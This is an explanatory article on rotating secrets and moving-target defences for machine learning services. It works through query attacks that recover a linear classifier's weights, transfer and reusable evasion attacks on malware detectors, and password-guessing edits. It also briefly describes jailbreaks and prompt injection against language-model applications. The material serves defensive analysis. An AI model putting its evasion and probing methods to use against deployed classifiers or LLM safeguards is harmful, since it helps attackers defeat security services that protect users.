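# Key rotation and moving-target defence for machine learning systems

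## What attackers learn from a fixed system, and what can be changed

A moving-target defence repeatedly changes some property of a system so that what an attacker has learned about it stops being valid. Rotation is the simpler practice of replacing a secret or a configuration, on a schedule or after an event such as a leak. Both are responses to the fact that an unchanging system gives attackers what DeLoach and Ou, computer scientists at Kansas State University, call "the advantage of time". In its glossary entry for *moving target defense*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists increasing attackers' uncertainty, shortening their window of opportunity and making probing take more resources, but it does not list keeping attackers out altogether.

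An attacker can learn more from a machine learning model than from most software, because every answer the model returns reveals something about where its errors lie. Changing the system can make some of that information useless. How much depends on what changes and on which stage of the attack relies on the system's earlier state.

### An attack on a malware classifier

Suppose a company sells malware detection as an online service. A customer sends a file to the service's endpoint, the network address where the model answers requests, along with an API key, a secret credential that grants access. The service turns the file into a list of numbers x (its features, such as its size or the system functions it calls) and uses a list of learned weights w to compute a score wᵀx. A positive score means "malicious" and a negative one means "innocent". *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based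 Defense* (Colbaugh, Glass and Zage, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, sets up the problem this way. Commercial detectors can use more elaborate functions, but an attacker approaches them in much the same way. The attacker has a malicious program that the service flags, and wants a version that still runs but isn't flagged.

An attacker can get access by stealing a customer's API key, which works until the company revokes it (makes it stop working). A company can issue a new key and forget to revoke the old one. Rotation doesn't stop an attacker who buys a subscription, because the company will send the new key to every subscriber, including the attacker. If the vendor ships its detector as a product, the attacker may not need the service at all. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a talk at the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Klein and Peters assumed an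 attacker who had a copy of the software in a private lab and could run it as often as they liked but couldn't take it apart.

The attacker can then probe the system with a query attack, which improves an input step by step using the target's responses. If the service returns its score, the attacker adds a small amount δ to feature j and resubmits the file. For a linear model, the score changes by δwⱼ, which reveals that weight, so m + 1 queries reveal the weights of all m features. Against a neural network, the same method gives only a local estimate of the slope. If the service returns only a verdict, the attacker has to search along the boundary between "malicious" and "innocent". Even so, NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

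This stage depends heavily on the target staying the same. If the service swaps w for new weights w′ between two queries, the attacker sees a difference of (w′ − w)ᵀx + δw′ⱼ. The first term has nothing to do with the feature under test and can easily outweigh the second. A swap after the attacker has finished probing does not corrupt these measurements.

Many attackers prefer to do most of their work away from the target system. They train a substitute model to imitate the target, look for weaknesses in the substitute, where they can inspect everything, and then try the result on the real system, a step called a transfer attack. Some methods train the substitute on the target's answers; others, as NIST notes, use a group of models and never query the target. Researchers used a substitute to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. (Copying a model for its own sake is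 called model extraction.) Transfer attacks depend much less on the target staying fixed, because different models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. A replacement model trained on the same data may well share the weakness that the attacker found by imitating its predecessor.

By either route, the attacker is looking for an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gives the wrong output. Altered malware must still work, which rules out many changes that would be possible with a photograph. In practice, attackers seem to take the obvious approach of making malicious items more like innocent ones. Colbaugh and colleagues tracked five important features over time in each of six datasets of spam, phishing and malware, and in 28 of the 30 cases the values for malicious items drifted towards those typical of innocent ones.

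Finally, the attacker reuses the file. A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so a file that passes once passes every time, for every customer who runs that model. The repeat evasion rate, which is how often one adversarial example succeeds when submitted repeatedly, is therefore 100%. Researchers found a "universal" evasion of this sort, a single method that worked across many files, against the malware model of Cylance, another security company. Reuse makes the effort of the earlier stages worthwhile for the attacker, and changing the model threatens this stage most directly.

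Some attackers put in less effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. These techniques don't require much knowledge of the particular model, so attackers who use them lose little when it changes.

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models face their own versions of the attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works on a fixed model, others can use it without searching for their own. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its own trusted instructions. For example, a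 web page that an assistant reads may contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. An injection may depend on guessing which markers the application uses to separate its instructions from the text it reads, and the developer can vary those markers.

### Keys that grant access and keys that alter the model

The word "key" covers two quite different things in this field, and much confusion about rotation comes from running them together.

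An access key decides whether the service answers. The service checks the key k and, if it is valid, returns f(x), where f is the model and x is the input. Because f does not depend on k, changing the key shuts out anyone who stole the old one but does not change which inputs the model gets wrong. In the malware case, the attacker may not need a key at the final step, because the intended victim's mail system will submit the file. Moving the endpoint to a new address also leaves the model's errors unchanged, as long as the same model runs behind it.

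The other kind of key is part of the computation. The service returns fₖ(x), and changing k gives a different function, which the defender hopes will make different errors. The key might determine which features the classifier uses, or how the service scrambles an input before passing it to the model. A file that an attacker has tuned against fₖ may then fail against the function with the new key. A defender would want this against query attacks and reuse, but changing the key doesn't guarantee it in the way that revoking a password guarantees the password will stop working. The new function may still make the old mistake, so the defender has to test whether it does.

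NIST's taxonomy similarly covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the platforms that host the models to conventional cybersecurity. A company needs defences against both, and success against one kind of attack is not evidence that it can stop the other.

### What to change, how to choose, and when

Designers of moving-target defences have to decide what changes, how the system picks its next configuration, and when it switches. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) represents a defence as a triple ⟨M, T, C⟩. C is the set of possible configurations, the movement function M maps the history of past configurations to the next one, and the timing function T determines when the system switches.

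For the malware service, C might be a set of possible API keys, a set of addresses, or a model pool (several models, one or more of which answers each query). In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) require so many possible values that an attacker cannot try them all. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but a pool of ten trained classifiers is small enough that an attacker could reasonably try to build one file that beats them all. Cho and colleagues also require that the change affect the attack surface, the parts of the system that an attacker engages with. Changing only the API key alters one part of that surface but leaves the model, which is also part of it, unchanged.

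The next state should be chosen at random. If the service cycles through classifiers A, B and C in order, an attacker who watches for long enough will learn the cycle and time the attack to suit, which is why Sengupta and colleagues insist that M be stochastic. Game theorists call a random choice among options with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. The best probabilities depend on the case. Colbaugh and colleagues state a theorem for their own model that if the attacker adapts well, or if the classifiers are all equally good, the defender does best to switch among them uniformly at random, and that this stays nearly optimal as those conditions loosen. Equal quality matters because, with one strong classifier and four weak ones, uniform switching sends four-fifths of the traffic to the weak ones.

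Cho and colleagues distinguish time-based changes, event-based changes made in response to something such as an intrusion alert, and hybrids of the two. The rotation period is the time, or the number of queries, between two changes. A period that is too long lets the attacker finish before the next change, while one that is too short wastes computing and interrupts service when nobody is attacking. Event-based changes avoid this waste, but only where the defender can detect the attack in time, and an attacker working on a substitute model in private sets off no alarm. A service can avoid relying on detection by setting a query budget, a number of queries after which it replaces its models whether or not anything looks wrong.

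### What to assume the attacker knows

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states it as the rule that security must lie only in the choice of keys. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed it as "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from both requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

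Applying the principle to the malware service means assuming that the attacker knows the type of model, the training method, the features, the size of the pool and the rotation schedule, but not the current key or random choice. A defence has to hold up against an adaptive attacker, who knows or infers how it works and designs the attack for it. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented by designing an attack for each. A rotation scheme is therefore inadequate if it works only while attackers don't know about the rotation.

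The analogy with ciphers has a limit that matters a good deal for keys of the second kind. Experience with one key of a good cipher doesn't help an attacker against the next. Nobody has shown anything similar for ordinary machine learning models, and NIST points out that the widely used algorithms have no information-theoretic proof of security. Two classifiers with different secret keys have usually learned from much the same data, and the attacker can learn from similar data too. An attacker without the key can therefore do better than guessing, and the length of the key is a very poor measure of how hard the attack is.

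### Where the idea came from

Moving-target defence developed in conventional computing. Cho and colleagues trace it to fault-tolerance work of the 1970s, such as n-version programming, in which different teams write the same program so that one bug does not make every version fail. In 2009 a US federal research programme, Networking and Information Technology Research and Development, singled out the concept under its present name. The research community that formed around it shuffled network addresses, port numbers, operating systems and the layout of programs in memory.

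DeLoach and Ou complained that little research showed moving-target defences working in real systems, and that the field had no standard definition of them. When Farris and Cybenko asked 120 cyber-defence experts about 39 techniques, randomising memory layouts or a processor's instruction set came out best for cost against effectiveness, and randomising networks came out worst. Cho and colleagues object that the survey counted only the attacker's workload as effectiveness. Still, the spread in the results suggests that changing a system is not worthwhile in itself.

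Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass, at Sandia, brought the idea to machine learning. In *Predictability-oriented defense against adaptive adversaries* (2012), they started from the premise that a defender gains both by anticipating how attackers will adapt and by being hard to anticipate. In *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (2013), they concentrated on classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer. The method described in the Sandia slides is to split the features at random into subsets, train one classifier on each, and schedule which classifier is active. They reported better results on spam and malware than with standard fixed methods, though they ran the tests themselves and chose the attacks.

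Two years later, Klein and Peters, who worked for the security vendor BluVector, criticised how the industry shipped its products. An attacker with a copy of a detector could be confident that the model had not changed since the last attempt, and that every other customer had the same one. To demonstrate the problem, they took standard attack programs, wrapped them with one encoder after another, and tested each version against a classifier trained on 20,000 innocent and 20,000 malicious files. Repeated attempts were enough to get past it.

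Their remedy was to let each customer retrain the model with local data, chiefly innocent files that the original had wrongly flagged. They built ten such variants, each with about 1,000 local files added. On the laboratory test set, the variants missed an average of 3.2% of malicious files, compared with 3.3% for the original. Any two variants shared about 46% of their errors, which the speakers presented as a sign of large diversity. The figure could equally be read as a sign of similarity, because two classifiers that each went wrong on about 3% of files, independently of each other, would share only about 3% of their errors. These were ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate evasions, so the overlap does not translate directly into an attacker's success rate, but it does show that two models can still have much in common after a change meant to make them different.

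## How much a change of secret can gain

An attacker may guess a secret, steal it, work it out gradually, or ignore it and keep trying. Changing the secret gains little against guessing, however often the defender does it. Against the other attacks, the gain depends mainly on how the rotation period compares with the time the attacker needs.

### Guessing

Suppose there are N equally likely secrets, and an attacker tests them one at a time, learning from each test only whether the guess was right. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point in the search, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2. If the defender instead draws a new secret at random from all N after every try, each guess has a 1/N chance of being right, and the average is N tries. Changing the secret therefore multiplies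 the average number of tries by 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than two. Changing it more than once between guesses doesn't help, because the next guess still has a 1/N chance of being right.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) worked out how much a change of secret gains for a defence in which the operating system loads parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that attackers don't know where to find the code they want to misuse. They attacked an Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, where the library they needed had 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible positions. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and the server started another with the same layout. The expected number of guesses was therefore about 32,768, and the attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials. Choosing a new layout after each crash would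 have doubled the expected number of guesses to 65,536.

Doubling the attacker's work is equivalent to adding one bit to the secret. Adding four bits would have multiplied the work by 16, and Shacham and colleagues thought that 64-bit machines, with at least 40 bits available for randomisation, would make this kind of attack impractical. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, find the same factor of two and note that it helps little when there are few possible secrets, because the attacker finishes quickly anyway, or when there are very many, because guessing was already hopeless. A 128-bit API key already has too many possible values to guess. With a pool of ten classifiers, an attacker who needs to guess which one is active will take 5.5 tries on average if it stays the same and ten if the service redraws it after each guess.

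Slowing the attacker down can gain much more than changing the secret. Shacham and colleagues considered a monitor that steps in after ten crashes in a minute, and objected that an attacker could avoid triggering it by causing only nine. But at that rate, 32,768 guesses would take about two and a half days instead of 216 seconds, roughly a thousandfold slowdown. An attacker with many target servers could spread the guesses among them, so the gain would often be smaller in practice.

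### Stealing

Someone who steals a key doesn't have to guess it and can use it until it stops working. If the defender replaces the key every T days and a theft is equally likely at any moment, the stolen key has T/2 days left on average. With 90-day rotation, the average is 45 days, though the actual figure could be anything from zero to 90. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game-theoretic study of thefts that the victim doesn't notice, makes the same calculation for an attacker who strikes at a random point between two of the defender's moves. The calculation assumes that the old key stops working as soon as the new one starts, which requires revoking the old key as well as issuing a new one.

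How much protection a change of secret gives depends on what the thief wants. A thief who wants to read a company's messages for a year will lose access in a month or two. One who needs an hour to copy a database will be stopped only if the secret changes during that hour. The chance of that is 1 in 2,160 with 90-day rotation, and still only 1 in 24 with daily rotation.

Rotation also gains very little if the thief can steal the replacement. Malware that copied the old key from an engineer's laptop can copy the new one too, so the thief loses access only until the second theft. The thief is also better informed than the defender. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that an attacker can test a stolen password by trying to log in, but a defender who resets the password doesn't learn whether anyone else had it.

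The half-period limit still helps when the theft was a one-off. Shacham and colleagues found frequent re-randomisation almost useless against guessing, but acknowledged that it can limit the damage when a memory layout leaks in some other way.

### Learning between changes

A query attack takes time, and changing the secret partway through can spoil it. If the attack needs time L and the defender changes the secret every T, an attacker who starts at a random moment will finish before the next change with probability max(0, (T − L)/T).

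For example, an attack that sends 80 queries at one a second lasts 80 seconds (L = 80). Daily rotation interrupts about 0.1% of such attempts, and hourly rotation about 2%. The defender would have to rotate every 160 seconds to interrupt half of them, and every 80 seconds to interrupt them all.

These percentages overstate the defender's advantage, because the attacker doesn't have to start at a random time. An attacker who can tell when the system has changed can begin immediately afterwards and will succeed whenever T is greater than L. Even an attacker who wasn't watching for the change can restart as soon as it makes the attack fail, which is at the beginning of a new period. Unless the defender can get T below L, rotation makes a persistent attacker waste at most one attempt.

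Evans and colleagues divide an attack into probing the system, constructing an exploit and launching it, and a change during any stage can stop the attack. Attackers can automate the construction stage, which once looked like the defender's opportunity, so the delay between a successful probe and the exploit may be only two round trips across the network. Evans and colleagues judge that changing the system often enough to interrupt such an attack would be too expensive for most services.

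Changing the secret may help more against attacks that collect it in pieces. Suppose an attacker can discover a four-byte key one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, even though the whole key has more than four billion possible values. If the defender changes the key every m probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m probes or start again. For m up to 256, the chance of finding them in time is the number of ways to choose which four of the m probes succeed, divided by 256⁴. If that chance is P, the chance of at least one success in j periods is 1 − (1 − P)ʲ.

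The table shows this for the rotation periods Evans and colleagues chose. The times are only illustrative and assume 150 probes a second, about the speed of the attack on Apache.

| Key changes | Chance of success in one period | Probes for a 90% chance overall | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | n/a | 1,024 at most, for certain success | 7 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 0.09% | 250,000 | 28 minutes |
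| Every 50 probes | 0.005% | 2.1 million | 4 hours |
| Every 25 probes | 0.0003% | 20 million | 36 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 years |

Rotation helps far more here than against guessing, because each change destroys the attacker's partial progress. Evans and colleagues still call a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, perhaps because the attack takes only a few hours (last column), which is not much of an obstacle when it is automated. Some systems may tolerate faster changes. Evans and colleagues cite a result where changing this sort of key every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. At 150 probes a second, that would be one change every 15 probes, and the attacker would need about eight days for a 90% chance of success.

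All of this assumes that each change erases all the attacker's progress. That's true for a random key, but not for a retrained classifier that keeps some of its predecessor's weaknesses. Suppose, as a rough model, that a fraction r of the attacker's progress survives each change. The attacker completes T seconds' worth of work in the first period, carries rT into the second, and adds another T. Over many periods the total approaches T/(1 − r), so the attack eventually finishes if T is greater than (1 − r)L and never finishes otherwise.

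In the example with L = 80 seconds, a rotation period of 60 seconds is short enough to stop the attack if none of the attacker's work survives a change of secret. If half survives, the attacker has 60 seconds' worth of work at the first change, keeps 30, and finishes 50 seconds into the second period. The defender would need to reduce T to 40 seconds, or to eight seconds if 90% survives. In practice, one second's worth of knowledge can't simply replace another, and r is hard to measure. Klein and Peters's retrained detectors shared errors, which suggests only that r may be well above zero.

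At r = 1, rotation gains nothing. Evans and colleagues call attacks of this kind circumvention attacks, because they don't rely on anything the defence changes. For example, randomising a web server's memory does nothing against SQL injection, in which the attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form field. The attack exploits the application's logic, which is the same under every memory layout.

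### Trying the same thing again

An attacker may not need to know the current secret. Suppose a service answers each query with a model chosen at random from a pool, and the attacker has a file that fools the chosen model with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30%, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 97% chance in ten.

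If the service had chosen one model at random and kept it, the file would have had a 30% chance of always passing and a 70% chance of never passing. Random switching removes both of these outcomes but doesn't change the average success rate. A spammer who sends a million messages may care mainly about that average, but an attacker who needs to infect only one machine benefits from switching because a file that fails once may pass on a later try.

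Fast switching can therefore help an attacker who resubmits the same file while hindering one who needs to query the same model many times. The tries are independent only if the service draws a new model for each. If it keeps the same model for a day, submitting the file five times in an hour amounts to one try, and reaching an 83% chance of success takes five days. But a query attack that takes 80 seconds can then easily finish before the model changes.

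In this example, the first submission has a 70% chance of failing, and a failure gives the service a sample of the malicious file and a reason to block the sender. An attacker can respond by using many accounts and altering the file slightly each time.

Evans and colleagues describe an alternative that does not depend on luck, in which the defender runs several variants of a program on every input and treats any disagreement as a sign of attack. The attacker then has to fool all of them at once. If five classifiers each had an independent 30% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling all five would be about 0.2%. However, classifiers with similar training are unlikely to be close to independent, and they also disagree about harmless files, which causes false alarms. Running five models for every query takes roughly five times as much computing as running one.

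### When to make the change

The calculations so far have treated the rotation period as given. Van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest devised a game, FlipIt, to study how the defender should choose the period when changes cost money and the attacker is making a similar calculation.

The two players compete for control of a resource, such as a key or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move. The defender's move might be a password reset, and the attacker's is a theft. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each move has a cost, k₀ for the defender and k₁ for the attacker, measured in units of time in control. A player's benefit is the fraction of time spent in control minus the average cost of moves per unit of time. The defender could stay in control by moving constantly, but the moves would cost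 more than control is worth.

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if an attacker can't observe the defender's timing, a regular schedule with a random starting point beats any other schedule with the same average rate, provided that the attacker and defender each draw the gaps between their moves independently from a fixed distribution. This is partly because a theft at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so irregular gaps give the thief more time. If a company changes its key exactly every 90 days, the stolen key lasts another 45 days on average, compared with 90 days if the gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days.

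A regular schedule may also deter the attacker entirely. Each theft gives the attacker T/2 of control on average and costs k₁, so stealing isn't worthwhile if T is less than 2k₁. For example, if stealing a key costs as much as ten days of control is worth, the defender can deter the attacker by changing the key more often than every 20 days.

The result is very different if the attacker learns, when stealing the key, when the defender last changed it. If the defender changes the key on a regular schedule, the attacker can then predict every future change, steal the key immediately after each one, and keep control practically all the time. The defender can still deter this attacker, but because each theft now gives the attacker control for almost all of T, the defender must change the key more often than every k₁. In the example, that means every ten days instead of every 20.

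van Dijk and colleagues' solution is to use the exponential distribution after all. It has no memory: the chance of a change in the next hour is the same whether the last one was a minute ago or a month ago. Knowing the time of the last change therefore gives the attacker no help in predicting the next. They prove that the attacker's best response is to steal at regular intervals, as someone with no information about the last change would, or to give up if the average gap between changes is k₁ or less.

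Random timing limits the defender's losses, but the attacker may still do better. In one case that van Dijk and colleagues worked out, each move cancels the benefit of five time units of control. The defender's best exponential schedule changes the secret about every 39 units on average, the attacker responds by stealing it about every 24, and the defender is in control only about a quarter of the time. After the deductions for moves, the defender's benefit is 0.13 and the attacker's is 0.54. With a regular schedule, the defender's benefit would be zero at best.

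A schedule that waits for a fixed time after each change before starting the random delay does better than one that starts the delay immediately. The defender and attacker both save money because they move less often. In simulations, the fixed wait raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs. For example, when a theft cost twice as much as a reset, the benefit rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Van Dijk and colleagues left open whether another random schedule would do even better.

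FlipIt's case for randomness depends on its assumption that theft is instantaneous. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, assume instead that an attack takes an exponentially distributed amount of time and fails if a reset happens before it finishes. Their attacker sees every reset. Against a regular schedule, the attacker's best plan is to start again immediately after each reset, or not to attack at all. The defender keeps control while the attack is in progress. A single interval minimises the defender's combined losses from attacks and resets, so varying it would increase them. Laszka and colleagues conclude that a regular schedule is best, say that this contradicts the lesson of FlipIt, and offer it as a justification for renewing passwords and keys periodically.

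In a model where attacks succeed at a constant rate λ and the defender resets the resource every T days, the attacker controls it for an average of T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ days in each period. Suppose an attack takes 30 days on average. With a reset every 90 days, the attacker has control for about 61 days in each period, or 68% of the time. Resetting every 30 days reduces this to about 11 days in each period, or 37% of the time.

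In this model, the defender does better never to rotate if one reset costs as much as the damage the attacker would do in the time an average attack takes (30 days in the example). Deterrence also does not last if there is only one attacker. Once the attacker quits, the defender saves money by stopping the resets, which makes attacking profitable again. A steady background of untargeted attacks, such as mass phishing, can give the defender a reason to keep resetting.

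Neither model quite fits a query attack, which takes time but a fairly predictable amount of it. If the attack always takes 80 seconds, changing the secret exactly every 60 seconds will always stop it, assuming that nothing the attacker has learned is still useful after a change. If the changes came at random with an average gap of 60 seconds, 26% of the gaps would be longer than 80 seconds. With an average gap of 160 seconds, random timing is better for the defender, because an attacker who starts straight after each change always succeeds against a regular schedule but only 61% of the time against a random one. A defender should therefore rotate at regular intervals if it can do so faster than the attacker can learn, and otherwise consider making the timing unpredictable.

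### What to change to, and what the switch costs

In FlipIt, every move costs the defender the same amount. When a defender has several configurations, some switches may cost much more than others. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) gives the example of a web application that can run on either of two databases and in either of two programming languages, giving up to four configurations. Changing only the database replaces one component, while changing both replaces two. The paper therefore assigns a cost s(c, c′), between 0 and 1, to each switch from configuration c to configuration c′. The defender's total utility is the sum, over all rounds, of the reward rₜ minus any switching cost. The reward is zero if the attack fails and negative if it succeeds.

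A defender who chooses uniformly at random among four configurations switches in three rounds out of four on average. If each switch reduces the defender's utility by 0.1, the average loss is 0.075 a round, and switching is worthwhile only if it reduces the damage from attacks by more than that.

The defender usually doesn't know in advance which configurations will suffer most. Without switching costs, some learning algorithms guarantee that the defender's total reward falls behind that of the best single configuration by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This guarantee is no longer meaningful when there are switching costs and the attacker can react to past choices. A fair comparison must then consider how the attacker would have behaved if the defender had kept one configuration throughout. Viswanathan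 and colleagues cite a proof that, by this measure, no algorithm can guarantee an average shortfall that tends to zero.

FPL-MTD is a heuristic algorithm that keeps an estimate of the reward from each configuration. In most rounds, it adjusts each estimate by a random amount, subtracts the cost of switching from the current configuration, and chooses the configuration with the highest result. Occasionally it chooses entirely at random, to learn about configurations it has seldom used. In tests with data from the US National Vulnerability Database, FPL-MTD and the algorithms proposed with it reportedly matched the best existing methods while using much less information about attackers. Counting switching costs makes FPL-MTD somewhat predictable, because it favours keeping the current configuration or making low-cost changes, and an attacker who knows the costs can expect this.

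In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) use simulations of a power grid to test how much that sort of predictability matters. Grid operators estimate the network's state from measurements and check that the measurements are consistent with one another. An attacker who knows the grid's electrical properties can falsify several measurements together so that they pass the check. The operator can make this knowledge out of date by using devices on the transmission lines to change the lines' reactance (a form of resistance to alternating current).

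The usual method calculates one best group of settings for each set of operating conditions. Similar conditions produce similar settings, so an attacker can learn them. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to propose five good alternatives each time. They then simulated an attacker who trained a neural network on past measurements and used it to construct false ones. The more history the attacker had, the fewer attacks the operator detected. Detection fell fastest with the single optimised plan, more slowly when the operator used the best of the five alternatives, and least when the operator chose among the five at random. Because the last two policies used the same five alternatives, the difference between them is good evidence that randomness itself helps. Xiao and Weng also tried a different generative model, and random choice again did better than taking the best alternative.

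More varied plans didn't cost more in these simulations. The new model's plans added an average of $1,700 an hour to the cost of generating electricity, compared with $5,300 for a conventional optimiser, because the model also found better settings. Those figures exclude wear on the devices from frequent switching, the kind of cost that s(c, c′) represents. The simulated attacker also made no special effort to recognise repeated settings, and Xiao and Weng leave attackers who do so to future work.

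## Rotating passwords, API keys and certificates

Organisations have rotated access secrets for decades, so there is better evidence about this than about rotating models. The evidence supports frequent replacement when software generates and installs the new secrets, but is much less favourable when people have to make them up.

### How long to keep a key

A key's cryptoperiod is the time for which it may be used. The main US government reference on managing keys is the fifth revision of Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), published by NIST. NIST (2025) has since drafted a sixth revision, which adds algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

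A short cryptoperiod limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. On average, that is half the rotation period. It also limits how much one theft exposes. If a company encrypts each month's customer files under a different key, a thief with the June key can read only June's files. Encryption keys are also rotated because every message gives a codebreaker more material to work on, and because the algorithm may turn out to be weak. An API key is a long random string that the server compares with its records. It doesn't encrypt anything, so theft is almost the only reason to rotate it.

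How long a key should last depends largely on how likely it is to leak, which depends on how many copies exist. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month. A key with one copy has about a 1.2% chance of leaking over a year, while a key on 40 engineers' laptops has about a 38% chance. A key inside a chip that never releases it can reasonably last longer than one in a text file. Rotation makes forgotten copies useless, such as the one on a former employee's machine. The owner also has to consider how much damage a thief could do and how much trouble replacing the key would cause.

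### Passwords

US Department of Defense guidance included regular password changes in 1985, when cracking a password could take months. Even then, expiry offered only modest protection against guessing. Suppose passwords are random and an attacker needs exactly a year to try them all. If the password stays the same, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If it changes every quarter, the attacker can try a quarter of the possibilities before each change, and the chance of success over the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. More frequent changes lower this towards 63%, but never below it. An attacker with ten times the computing power would finish in about five weeks, so quarterly changes would make no difference.

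The better argument for expiry is that it locks out someone who has already stolen a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using 51,141 password hashes (the scrambled form in which a server stores passwords) from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. Account holders had to choose a new password every three months and could not reuse one within a year. The researchers cracked about 61% of the hashes, and for 7,752 accounts they recovered at least one password that the holder had later replaced.

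For each account, the researchers randomly chose a known password and a later one, then tried to turn the old one into the new one by applying up to three small edits in a row. They had 534 edits to choose from, which could, for example, raise a digit, double a punctuation mark, change a letter's case or move a block of characters. They used four-fifths of the accounts to learn which edits people made most often, then tried those first on the remaining fifth.

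The search found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds each on average. The 41% figure applies to an attacker who can test guesses in private, for example against a file encrypted with the new password. A login page may lock the account after a few failures. Five guesses would have got an attacker into 13% of accounts, and ten into 18%.

The edits were predictable. The ten most successful all either added one to a digit or replaced a punctuation mark with the one on the next key, such as ! with @. The success rate rose to 63% where the holder had previously made one password by editing another. Strong passwords weren't much protection. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by estimated password strength, the search succeeded for 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but for 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest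 that people who have put effort into one good password may be unwilling to do it again, though they didn't test this.

These figures exclude every account where the researchers couldn't crack any password, and the holders of those accounts may have been more careful. But even if the search had failed on every excluded account, it would still have worked on about 31% of all 10,374 accounts.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that it may be appropriate to abolish password expiry, perhaps in exchange for requiring much stronger passwords. Their results are not quite as damning as that suggests, because a thief with only five guesses at the new password would have lost access to 87% of the accounts. But the thief could have used the old password for up to three months first, and every holder had to invent about four passwords a year to get even this protection.

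The present US rule is close to what they proposed. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from requiring periodic password changes, but make them force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. A password used as the only login factor must have at least 15 characters, and the service must check it against a list of common and compromised passwords. In the terms used for moving-target defences, NIST has replaced time-based rotation with event-based rotation. Event-based rotation can miss a thief who quietly reads someone's email, because this may leave no evidence.

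The same guidelines set strict limits on how long a login lasts. When someone logs in, the server issues a session secret so that the person doesn't have to enter a password for every page. The session should end within 24 hours at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, and must end within 12 hours at the highest. Nobody has to think up or remember a session secret, so replacing it daily causes little trouble.

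Randomly generated keys avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. If a computer draws each 128-bit key independently, expired keys don't help a thief guess the current one. The problem would return if a script built each new key from the old one and the date, or if anyone holding an API key could use it to create or download its replacement.

### Certificates

Website certificates are the largest experiment in automated rotation. A TLS certificate is a certificate authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. The site's server holds the matching private key. Anyone else who has that key and can intercept the site's traffic can impersonate the site until the certificate expires.

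Outsiders can end up with a valid key without stealing it. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) looked for certificates that were still valid after a change that meant the wrong person might hold the key. It found over 300 domains a day where someone had compromised the key, and another 1,200 a day where the domain had a new owner but the previous one could still have a working certificate. The largest group, 7,700 a day, had left a hosting company that had managed their certificates and therefore had access to the keys. The study had no data on how many of these anyone exploited.

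The certificate authority can revoke such a certificate, but many programs never check whether it has done so. The Internet Society describes Chrome's support for revocation as limited in scope, and Ma and colleagues note that browsers that do check often accept the certificate if they get no answer. An attacker who is already intercepting the traffic can block the answer.

Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90. Their abstract reports a 75% fall in outsiders' access to valid keys. The introduction gives lower figures, which they call optimistic, of 42% to 70% fewer stale certificates and 29% to 67% fewer total days of staleness. If every certificate had lasted 398 days, the 90-day limit would have cut the average time left on a stale one by 77%. But some authorities, including Let's Encrypt, were already issuing 90-day certificates, which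 the limit would not have affected.

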